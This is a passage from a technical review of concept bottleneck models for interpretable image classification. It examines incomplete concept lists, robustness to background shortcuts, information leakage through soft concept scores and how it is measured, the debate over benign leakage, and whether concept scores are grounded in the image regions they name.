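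| 3,000 | 1.65 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

With a complete list of concepts, the bottleneck model's error is 30% lower than the black box's at 3,000 examples, but only 1% lower at 100,000. The analysis assumes that the answer depends on x only through the concepts, so the bottleneck model never does worse in the limit the bound describes, and the analysis can't show how much accuracy a bottleneck can lose.

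In the last column, the answer also depends on a property of x that is unrelated to the listed concepts and contributes a variance of 0.05. The black box can learn this property from x, so its error stays the same. The bottleneck model misses it however many examples it has. Its error is still lower than the black box's with 10,000 examples, because it avoids more error from noise than it adds by missing the property, but its error is higher with 100,000. The two errors are equal at about 21,000 examples.

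This analysis may not explain why the bottleneck did well on the knee data. It predicts a large advantage only when σ_Y², the variation in the grade that the concepts don't explain, is much greater than the noise in the concepts. But σ_Y² could be small, because radiologists largely derive the grade from the concepts, and the concepts could be noisy, because only one reader assessed most of them. Koh and colleagues offer the analysis as a sketch of what a fuller theory might look like.

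Later theory mostly compares one bottleneck design with another. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) starts from a standard bound, in which a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with more data. Constraining the concept layer more tightly can reduce the complexity term, but it can also raise the training error. The bound improves if the complexity term falls by more than the training error rises. This generalizes the trade-off in the table, although a better bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

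*Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) proves that a looser, partial bottleneck, in which only some of the middle units have to match labelled concepts, generalises better than an ordinary one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead derives a better bound for a tighter bottleneck, which limits how much information passes into the concepts. Neither result identifies which concepts a developer should label.

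### When the list leaves something out

A concept set is incomplete if the input holds information about the answer beyond what the true concept values provide. In the notation of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, this means that

I(Y; X | C) > 0,

where X is the input, C the concepts and Y the answer. The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much uncertainty about the answer would disappear if someone who already knew the concepts also saw the input.

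The paper's example is a classifier that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. Suppose its only concepts are "four legs" and "long tail", and the photographs show lizards and salamanders in equal numbers. Both animals have both properties, so a model given only the true concept values can't tell them apart and is right half the time. A model could tell them apart from the photograph, because lizards have scales and salamanders don't. The concepts are missing exactly one bit of information about the class, and adding "scales" supplies it.

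*Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) deliberately creates such a gap with the CelebA face photographs. The answer depends on eight yes-or-no attributes, but the model has concepts for only six of them. Each combination of those six leaves up to four possibilities that the model can't distinguish using the concepts alone.

Whether CUB is incomplete depends on which labels one uses. *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts the 112 class-level concepts as complete by construction, since every species has its own list of values. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete because they use the original labels for each photograph. They trained three kinds of classifier to name the species from those labels alone. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time.

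That figure doesn't measure only what the attribute list leaves out, because workers' mistakes and hidden body parts also lower it. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as the centre of a plausible range, and accept that a model might find finer evidence in the image than a yes-or-no label records. The completeness of the class-level labels isn't very informative either, because the labels would also be complete if each species had a different arbitrary code of 112 zeros and ones.

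### Removing concepts from the bird list

*In Defense of Information Leakage* also reports that training with fewer of CUB's concepts lowers task accuracy more in independent models, whose label predictor learns only from true concept values, than in models whose training lets more information through. With 22 concepts, from seven of the 28 concept groups chosen at random, an independent model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra units that didn't have to match any concept was right 73.3% of the time.

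The paper attributes the difference to leakage, meaning that the scores can carry information that the concept labels lack. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports a similar pattern when varying λ, the weight on the concept loss. With incomplete concept sets, task accuracy fell when λ was high but stayed about the same as with complete sets when λ was low.

Mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts also lower the independent model's accuracy, so missing information may not explain all of its errors. A better concept predictor could prevent the concept mistakes, but supplying the missing information would require new concepts or another route from the image to the answer.

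*Measuring What Matters* (2026) separates such causes with a synthetic task about robots, in which the researchers know which concept is missing. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, encoded the missing concept but made little use of it. So even when the concept layer contains the missing information, the label predictor may not use it well.

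### Choosing concepts and using them well

An ordinary bottleneck model usually benefits from more concepts, although very rare ones can lower its accuracy, as they did on the knee x-rays. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) trained several designs on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With more concepts, the ordinary model became more accurate, while models that combine concepts by strict logical rules became less accurate. A rule that requires a black wing, a curved beak and a white belly fails if the model gets any one of them wrong. If each concept is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, ten concepts are all correct 74% of the time and 112 concepts only 3%. A weighted sum can still give the right answer when a few concepts are wrong, because the correct ones can outweigh them.

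When experts have no standard list of concepts for a task, Koh and colleagues suggest asking people to identify them. They cite a 2015 system by Cheng and Bernstein in which online workers described what distinguished selected pairs of examples, and their answers were used to train models for tasks such as recognising a painting's artist. This seems a good way to look for missing information, since someone comparing a lizard with a salamander would probably mention the scales.

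A developer may also be able to get more accuracy from existing labels. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, gave the concept predictor a second output that predicts the answer directly. This output helps shape the shared layers during training, but the final answer still comes from the concept scores. On CUB, the model reached 83.6%, against 80.1% for an ordinary joint model and 82.3% for the black box. On images of tumour tissue, it reached 53.4%, against 51.1% for the black box, although all three ordinary bottlenecks did worse than the black box.

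Some of the gain on CUB depends on soft scores. When Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained the same model with yes-or-no concept values, its accuracy was 82.1%, about the same as the black box's.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Concept labels might also help when conditions change after training. An image classifier can learn to recognise a bird species partly by its habitat, and then fail when the bird appears somewhere else. Koh and colleagues built a version of CUB called TravelingBirds to test whether bottleneck models are less prone to this error.

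They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of different kinds of location. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. They shuffled these pairings for the test, so the black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in the test.

The black box named the wrong species in 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. The black box, which didn't use concept labels, therefore made about 30% more errors, although it had been the most accurate of the four on the ordinary photographs.

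Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. In the training images, each species always appears in the same kind of place, so the place reliably predicts the species. A concept such as "black wing" belongs to at least ten species and therefore appears in at least ten kinds of place. Because no single kind of place accounts for the concept, the wing itself becomes a relatively more useful clue.

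Sharing concepts across species weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. In training, the kind of place still determines the species and, because the labels are class-level, all 112 concept labels. A concept predictor could therefore learn which ten kinds of place go with black wings. The bottleneck models seem to have relied on the background to some extent. Their concept error was about 7%, roughly double its level on ordinary photographs, and they misidentified the species in almost half of the images. Some of these errors may also come from the artificial look of the pasted images.

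The experiment can't separate the effects of the concept labels and the bottleneck, because it didn't include a multitask network, which learns from the same labels without a bottleneck. Such a network might be just as robust. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and warn that the result depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. They don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

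### Later tests of robustness

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested a similar claim with plain coloured backgrounds. Each species appeared against its own colour in 80% of the training images. One test set kept this pattern, and in another the match fell to 30%. They also trained models to classify faces as male or female using data in which blonde hair was a clue to "female", then tested them on data with more blond men. In a third test, they applied seven kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to ordinary images.

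The table gives task accuracy in percent.

| Test | Black box | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shuffled places (Koh and colleagues) | 37.3 | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Birds, colours match in 80% (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou) | 86.9 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| Birds, colours match in 30% (same study) | 27.7 | 30.9 | 30.8 | 32.9 |
| Faces, hair colour as in training (same study) | 96.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
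| Faces, more blond men (same study) | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Birds, corrupted images (same study) | 63.3 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |

All three bottlenecks beat the black box when the bird colours changed, but only by three to five points, compared with 13 to 15 points on TravelingBirds. These results have spreads of two to three points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. A model that used only the background colour would be right about 80% of the time on the first coloured test and 30% on the second. The bottleneck models' results are close to both figures, so these models probably relied heavily on the colour, as the black box did.

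On the faces, only the joint model was more robust than the black box. On corrupted images, none of the bottlenecks had a clear advantage. This fits Koh and colleagues' explanation, because sharing concepts across species weakens the link between a species and its background but doesn't make a blurred wing easier to see.

The choice of concepts matters because a concept can itself describe a misleading feature. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually matches the type of bird. Bottleneck models relied on background concepts when their concept lists included them. Retraining a linear bottleneck model with only the bird-related concepts raised its performance on the groups where it did worst by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its overall performance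 by 0.04.

Deleting the background concepts' weights without retraining worked less well. Performance improved on landbirds pictured over water but fell sharply on waterbirds, even those pictured over water, because the label predictor had learned to recognise waterbirds largely by the water. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) also cautions that bottleneck models can reduce reliance on shortcuts but don't guarantee it, and that they often do worse than end-to-end models when the concepts are incomplete or contain the shortcut.

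In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested three bottleneck designs on corrupted images and found a way to choose more robust concepts. The designs were built without human concept labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about models trained on labelled concepts. Under the strongest corruptions, average accuracy on CUB fell from 75–78% to 16–29%, and the highest-scoring concept changed in at least 89% of images. A linear classifier on the same image features, with no bottleneck, was more accurate than all three designs on both clean and corrupted images.

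The researchers then measured how much each concept's score changed when they corrupted an image, removed the concepts whose scores changed most, and retrained the label predictor on clean images. Accuracy on moderately corrupted bird photographs rose by 1.8 to 9.5 points. Keeping a random subset of the same size never helped. The model with the largest gain kept only a quarter of its concepts and lost half a point of accuracy on clean images.

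## Can concept scores carry information that the concept labels do not?

In Alshami and colleagues' tests on PartImageNet, a soft bottleneck model was right 71% of the time, while a classifier given the true part labels was right only about 12% of the time. The soft model's label predictor receives only the concept scores, so those scores must contain information that the concept labels do not, which researchers call leakage.

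### Two black wings

Suppose a model has one concept, "black wing", and has to tell apart two species that both have black wings. The true concept value is 1 for both, so a label predictor that receives true values cannot distinguish them. But if the concept predictor outputs 0.91 for every photograph of one species and 0.97 for every photograph of the other, a label predictor that receives these scores can put the boundary at 0.94 and classify every photograph correctly.

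A person reading these scores would conclude that both birds very probably have black wings. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100% and does not reveal the problem.

Joint training rewards this arrangement. Lowering one species' score from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the average concept loss by about 0.03, while telling the species apart lowers the loss on the answer by up to ln 2, or 0.69. That maximum reduction is more than 20 times the increase even when the concept loss has a weight of λ = 1, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds.

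With more concepts, a model can also encode information in the relative sizes of the scores. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Both animals have both properties, but the label predictor can distinguish them by which score is higher. A user would have to know in detail how the concept predictor assigns scores to understand why a small change in "fur" changes the prediction from cat to dog.

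### One concept at a time

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training models to grade the OAI knee x-rays using only one concept, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' value for the same concept. The table gives the error (RMSE) on the scale from 0 to 3.

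| Source of the concept values | One concept: range | One concept: average | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint models predicted the grade much better from one predicted concept than is possible from that concept's true value. More accurate concept prediction can't explain this, because the comparison already uses the radiologists' label as the true value. The best one-concept model, at 0.44, was as accurate as Koh and colleagues' black box. A grade is a single number, so one score can encode it fully, and a score named after one finding had evidently become close to a predicted grade.

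The test may overstate how much the usual ten-concept model leaks. Since λ multiplies each concept's loss, a one-concept model puts a tenth as much total weight on concepts as a ten-concept model does. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the result depends on λ, but they kept the value Koh and colleagues used. Leakage would also help the ten-concept model less, because its concepts largely define the grade.

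The sequential model had a lower error than the radiologists' labels for nine of the ten concepts, by about 0.05 on average, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the labels. The sequential model's concept predictor never learned from the grades, so joint training can't be the only source of extra information. Some of this information may be harmless, because radiologists record a spur on a coarse scale, whereas a continuous score can separate a small spur from a slightly larger one in the same category. This extra detail counts as leakage under the usual definition, even though the score still measures the named concept.

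With all ten concepts, the true values gave an error of 0.16 and the models 0.42 to 0.44. The concepts therefore contain almost everything needed for the grade, and most of the models' error comes from predicting them from the x-ray. This comparison can't reveal leakage, because a model that predicts the concepts poorly can do worse than the true values and still leak. The change from one concept to ten is more informative about leakage. Nine extra concepts lowered the sequential model's error from 0.64 to 0.42, but the joint model's only from 0.47 to 0.42, because the joint model's single score already carried most of the information the other nine could add.

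On the bird data, Margeloiu and colleagues estimated how much each concept influenced the predicted species, and compared this with its influence in a predictor that receives true concepts. The agreement (R²) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They conclude that the models use concepts as proxies for the species. This evidence is weaker than the knee test, because a predictor can weight 112 overlapping attributes in many ways and still make the same predictions.

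### Leakage without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only method that meets the aims of a concept bottleneck model. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then showed that training the concept predictor without the task labels doesn't prevent leakage if the label predictor learns from soft scores.

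In one experiment, researchers took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct label for both was "no" on every image. A classifier that uses only these labels to predict whether a digit is odd or even should be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained a concept predictor on the labels and froze it, then trained a label predictor on its probabilities, which was right 69% of the time.

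A soft score for "four" can carry extra information because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does, so it may get a slightly higher score, which the label predictor can use to predict that the digit is odd. In the experiment, the "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

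Soft scores leaked information even when the concepts were meaningless. When the researchers defined concepts by random boundaries through the space of images, the scores again captured much of how the data varied, and they captured more as the number of concepts grew. A score's usefulness is therefore poor evidence about the concept it is named after. For example, the predicted probability of worsening tremors may help to predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease don't tend to occur together in the data.

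Another experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The data were generated from three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive, but the model had concepts for the signs of only two of them. When those two signs differ, the answer depends on the third number, so a classifier given the true concept values can only guess. That classifier reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.875, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the three numbers were independent.

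Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The unit did not consistently represent the third sign, and it sometimes held information about the other two.

### Measuring leakage

The main definitions use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true value of a concept, Ĉ_i its score and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when

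I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

so that the score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the score contains more information about another concept than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).

In the black-wing example, the true value is the same for both species, so it gives zero bits about which one is in the picture. The score gives one bit, which is enough to distinguish two equally common species. If one species also has a curved beak and the other a straight one, the wing score gives one bit about the beak too, and the model has both kinds of leakage.

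Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues turn these ideas into two measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that scores carry about the answer, averaged over the concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that pairs of scores carry about each other, averaged over the pairs. The researchers found that both measures strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. This is evidence that leakage has practical consequences.

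However, a model can have a low value without relying on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* computed both measures for four designs, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098, while an energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together, had only 0.002. The energy-based model's value was so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the prediction didn't require its concept scores to carry extra information.

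Subtracting one quantity from the other can also hide leakage. If a model often misreads wings, its wing score loses some of the information that the true concept has about the species. Leaked information can offset this loss and make the difference zero. Measuring what the score adds about the species once the true concept is known, I(Ĉ_i; Y | C_i), would avoid this problem.

A simpler check is to train a model on shuffled concept labels and see whether it can still do the task. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the accuracy of hard bottlenecks fell to chance or close to it. A design built without human concept labels, which predicts the task label from continuous scores, was almost as accurate with shuffled concepts as with the real ones.

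### What hard scores cost

Passing only yes-or-no values to the label predictor removes the difference between concept scores such as 0.91 and 0.97. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with soft scores, which could only come from leakage, and fell to about 0.5 with hard scores, as expected for uninformative concepts.

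Even with hard concepts, a model can use a long list of them as a code for the answer, whatever the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple data. For example, ten lines can divide a plane into as many as 56 regions, so knowing which side of each line a point lies on can locate it quite precisely. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the labels themselves contain the information.

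Hard scores usually lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues identify two reasons. The concept list may be incomplete, or the concept predictor may treat related concepts as independent. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the concept predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. If it draws the two values separately, a quarter of the draws have both and a quarter have neither. A label predictor given soft scores can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but one given hard scores receives an impossible combination half the time.

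Their solution is to predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking account of the values already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

The model is autoregressive, so once it has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Its label predictor still learns only from true yes-or-no concept values. The table gives results on CUB with the 112 class-level concepts. "All concepts right" is the share of photographs for which the model got every concept right, a much stricter measure than average concept accuracy.

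| Model | Task accuracy (%) | All concepts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9 | 46.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4 | 47.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The plain hard model was 3.2 points less accurate than the best soft one, and using an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts in sequence, reduced the gap to one point. On a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital patients' vital signs, the autoregressive model scored 48.5%, slightly better than the best soft model's 48.0%. So a model can avoid leakage with little or no loss of performance when the concept list is complete, as it was in both tasks.

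The comparison somewhat favours the hard models. Their label predictor on CUB had a hidden layer, while the soft models' predictor was linear. The hard models also trained for longer. The autoregressive model took about 4.6 hours of computing and the soft models about 53 minutes.

Longer training may also explain part of the difference in concept accuracy, which Havasi and colleagues attribute to leakage. Leakage can't account for the soft independent model's low concept accuracy, because its concept predictor learns from the concept labels alone, just like the plain hard model's. On the hospital data, where the two models trained for equally long, they had the same concept accuracy. The joint model with λ = 0.01 is better evidence for the researchers' view, because it named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs while almost never getting every concept right.

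When the list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no values, 100 of them for CUB. It closed the gap between hard and soft models that had only some of the concepts, which suggests that the soft models had been leaking this same information. The user can also have the model average over the side channel and answer from the named concepts alone. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

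completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

A value of 1 means the image adds nothing to the concepts, and 0 means the concepts are useless for the task. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that such side channels are hard to interpret and to separate cleanly from the concepts.

### Penalising everything except the concept

An ordinary concept loss trains each score to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the score from carrying other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) introduces a minimal concept bottleneck model, which also has to make each score predictable from the concept's true value. Two birds with black wings should then get the same score for that concept.

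For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score, which is a logit, towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the black-wing example, the probabilities 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to logits of about 2.3 and 3.5, so training pushes both towards 3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Even before training moves the two scores, a label predictor that used the best possible boundary could tell them apart only about 72% of the time because of this noise.

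The researchers tested this by leaving some known properties out of the concept list and checking whether the scores still revealed them. The leakage figures in the table are the percentage of the uncertainty about these properties that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm. "Strict" means the largest γ.

| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: strict | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: strict | Task accuracy: hard autoregressive |
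|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |

On the two sets of artificial scenes, the penalty removed all measured leakage and most of the task accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck had been almost perfect at naming shapes from concepts that carry little information about shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, because the concept scores stayed equally accurate and the model only stopped using other information. That is reasonable if the goal is predictions that rest on the concepts, but a user who needs correct answers would do better to find more concepts.

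The penalty was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any leakage. On CUB it removed about a third but lowered accuracy by four points, and the differences in leakage were close to the variation between training runs. The researchers acknowledge that removing all leakage is still difficult on varied images.

They report that concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. Alshami and colleagues found only 72% for the same design in their benchmark, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the model is trained.

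On Shapes3D, the ordinary model's scores also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing direction, which was irrelevant to the task. The penalty eliminated this leakage completely, even at its weakest setting, where task accuracy was still 100%. As in the experiment with digits, information can remain in soft scores because nothing in training removes it.

### Designs that make room for more

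Some designs deliberately let through information that the concept labels lack. One reason to do this, given in *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), is that an ordinary bottleneck has to sacrifice either concept accuracy or task accuracy when the concepts don't predict the answer well.

*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a hybrid bottleneck, which adds m unlabelled units to the k concept scores and passes all k + m numbers to the label predictor. The extra units are a simple side channel that learns during training whatever helps predict the answer, which may include the listed concepts.

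A concept embedding model instead represents each concept by a list of numbers. For every image, it computes one list for the concept being present, c_i⁺, and another for its being absent, c_i⁻. It also estimates the probability p̂_i that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture of the two:

ĉ_i = p̂_i c_i⁺ + (1 − p̂_i) c_i⁻.

With 16 numbers per concept, 22 concepts give the label predictor 352 numbers instead of 22. When a user corrects "black wing" to present, the model sets p̂_i to 1 and passes on only c_i⁺. The model computes that list of numbers from the image, so even after the correction the list can still contain information about the beak or the background.

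*Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced the design, argues that it is better than a hybrid bottleneck because the extra capacity belongs to particular concepts. The paper also uses a technique called RandInt, which corrects randomly chosen concepts during training so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

The drawback of concept embedding models is that they have more leakage, of several kinds. The user sees only the probability p̂_i, while the label predictor receives the whole list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues found that these models have interconcept leakage as well as the task leakage that the design intends. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on MPI3D, concept embedding models removed 43% of the uncertainty about the omitted property, more than the black box's 35%.

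### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a fault. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call it the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, disputes this in a 2026 position paper, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The paper argues that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, which often makes a model without leakage too inaccurate to use.

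Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Divide each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder R_i. Sufficiency requires the remainders together, R, to hold everything that the image adds to the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localization requires that the information a concept contributes to the answer be in C̄_i, where a correction can change it. In the lizard and salamander example, leakage is benign if R encodes whether the animal has scales and only the "four legs" score encodes the number of legs.

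To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training objective, the loss under full intervention:

L_int = average of −log p(y | x, with every concept set to its true value).

Once every concept is correct, the model can lower this loss further only by using the remainder. More formally, the smallest loss that a label predictor can reach is the uncertainty left in the answer, H(Y | C, R), which equals

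H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means increasing the information in R about the answer. However, the proof assumes localization, so it can't show that localization occurs. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it should, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using the corrected concept values is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

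The main evidence comes from CUB with 22 concepts, where a hybrid bottleneck with 500 extra units, trained with this term, reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independent model. The hybrid's concept scores were almost as good, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. It was also more accurate on average over the whole range of corrections, and with several concepts corrected it did better than the independent model with all 22 corrected.

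The paper also compares how the independent model and the hybrid trained with the new term use the concepts. Both have linear label predictors, so one can list the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the new term shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why one should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid.

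### How far the defence goes

These results refute the claim that a model must become unresponsive to corrections if it lets extra information through. They are less convincing about interpretability, because none of the measures shows how much a given prediction depends on the 500 unlabelled units. The AUC measures only the accuracy of the 22 concept scores, which could be perfect even if the model did not use them to make its predictions.

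The comparison of weights is more relevant but has a similar gap. Five weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so many small weights can have a larger total than the five largest. The unlabelled units also have no fixed range, so a small weight on a large value can have a large effect. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges using these measures because earlier work used them, and argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be falsified until someone defines interpretability.

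But one can define and test a narrower property, as Debot and Marra did by disconnecting side channels from the input. The accuracy figures give a rough idea of what this test might find. The independent model got 52.4% of the test photographs wrong. The hybrid was 25.7 percentage points more accurate, so it must have got at least 49% of those photographs right. The listed concept scores were probably not enough to produce the answer for many of these.

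It is also unclear whether the extra units carry only information that the concept list omits. In Marcou and colleagues' tests, the true values of 22 bird attributes were enough to identify 85% of the photographs, so wrongly predicted concepts were a larger problem than missing ones. If the same holds here, the 500 units may provide a second estimate of the listed attributes. Localization is supposed to rule this out, but the paper doesn't measure it directly in the hybrid.

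The paper also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the concepts are incomplete. This conflates two things a user might want explained: why a bird belongs to its species, and why the model made its prediction. A hard bottleneck with 22 concepts may be unable to explain the first, but its prediction follows entirely from the 22 values shown, even when it is wrong, unlike the hybrid's prediction.

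The disagreement with the critics of leakage is smaller than the title suggests. Espinosa Zarlenga counts any extra route from image to answer as leakage, while Havasi and colleagues recommend such a route as a way to avoid leakage. In both designs, separate units carry the missing information, and the user at least knows that these units exist. The 73.3% is therefore evidence for side channels, but little evidence in favour of a "black wing" score that also distinguishes two species without the user's knowledge.

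Verghese and colleagues found that training under full intervention doesn't reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the concern that leaked information may include shortcuts, because all neural networks can learn them. They can, but a bottleneck is supposed to make shortcuts easier to notice. If a hybrid model recognises a bird by the forest behind it, any of the 500 unlabelled units can carry information about the forest while all 22 concept scores look right.

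## Do the bird benchmark's concept scores respond to the features they name?

A model could recognise crows by their heads and so give every photograph of a crow a score of exactly 1 for "black tail". The score would be correct, and it would have no leakage because it equals the label. But it would still be 1 if a branch hid the tail or someone painted the tail white. Such a score lacks grounding, because it doesn't depend on the part of the image that shows the concept.

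Rounding scores to yes or no limits leakage, but it doesn't fix the grounding problem in the crow example. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) also separate the two problems in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. Leakage concerns the information a score contains, while grounding, which they call locality, concerns the pixels that determine the score.

### Maps of the pixels behind a score

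The first evidence came from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. Margeloiu and colleagues mainly used integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns an image of random noise into the photograph and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", the maps from three methods all missed the leg.

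Independent models produced much the same saliency maps as joint ones. The independent models' concept predictors never learn directly from species labels, so joint training can't be the only cause. But the evidence is a few pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. A map that covers the whole bird could result from an imprecise saliency method or from a concept score that is poorly tied to the feature it names.

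CUB allows a more systematic test because workers marked the positions of 15 body parts. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) cropped each photograph to the bird and used Grad-CAM++ to find the peak of each concept's map. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak. A concept passes if the body part it names is inside the box.

Ordinary bottleneck models passed 11.7% to 26.2% of the time, depending on which of eight backbones they used. Models with yes-or-no scores did about as badly, at 10.4% to 28.1%. If the images are 224 pixels wide, the usual size for these backbones, the box covers 16% of each one. A box centred on a random point would then contain a part near the middle of the image about 16% of the time, so some of these models did no better than chance.

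Huang and colleagues also give an example that doesn't rely on a map. One model put the probability that a bird had a "gray forehead" at 86.4%. After they removed the bird's head from the image, the probability was still 82.7%.

They suspected that averaging features over the whole image discards information about location, so they built a model that matches small regions to learned examples of bird parts. With a ResNet-18 backbone, this model passed the test 62.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model, and was slightly better at identifying species.

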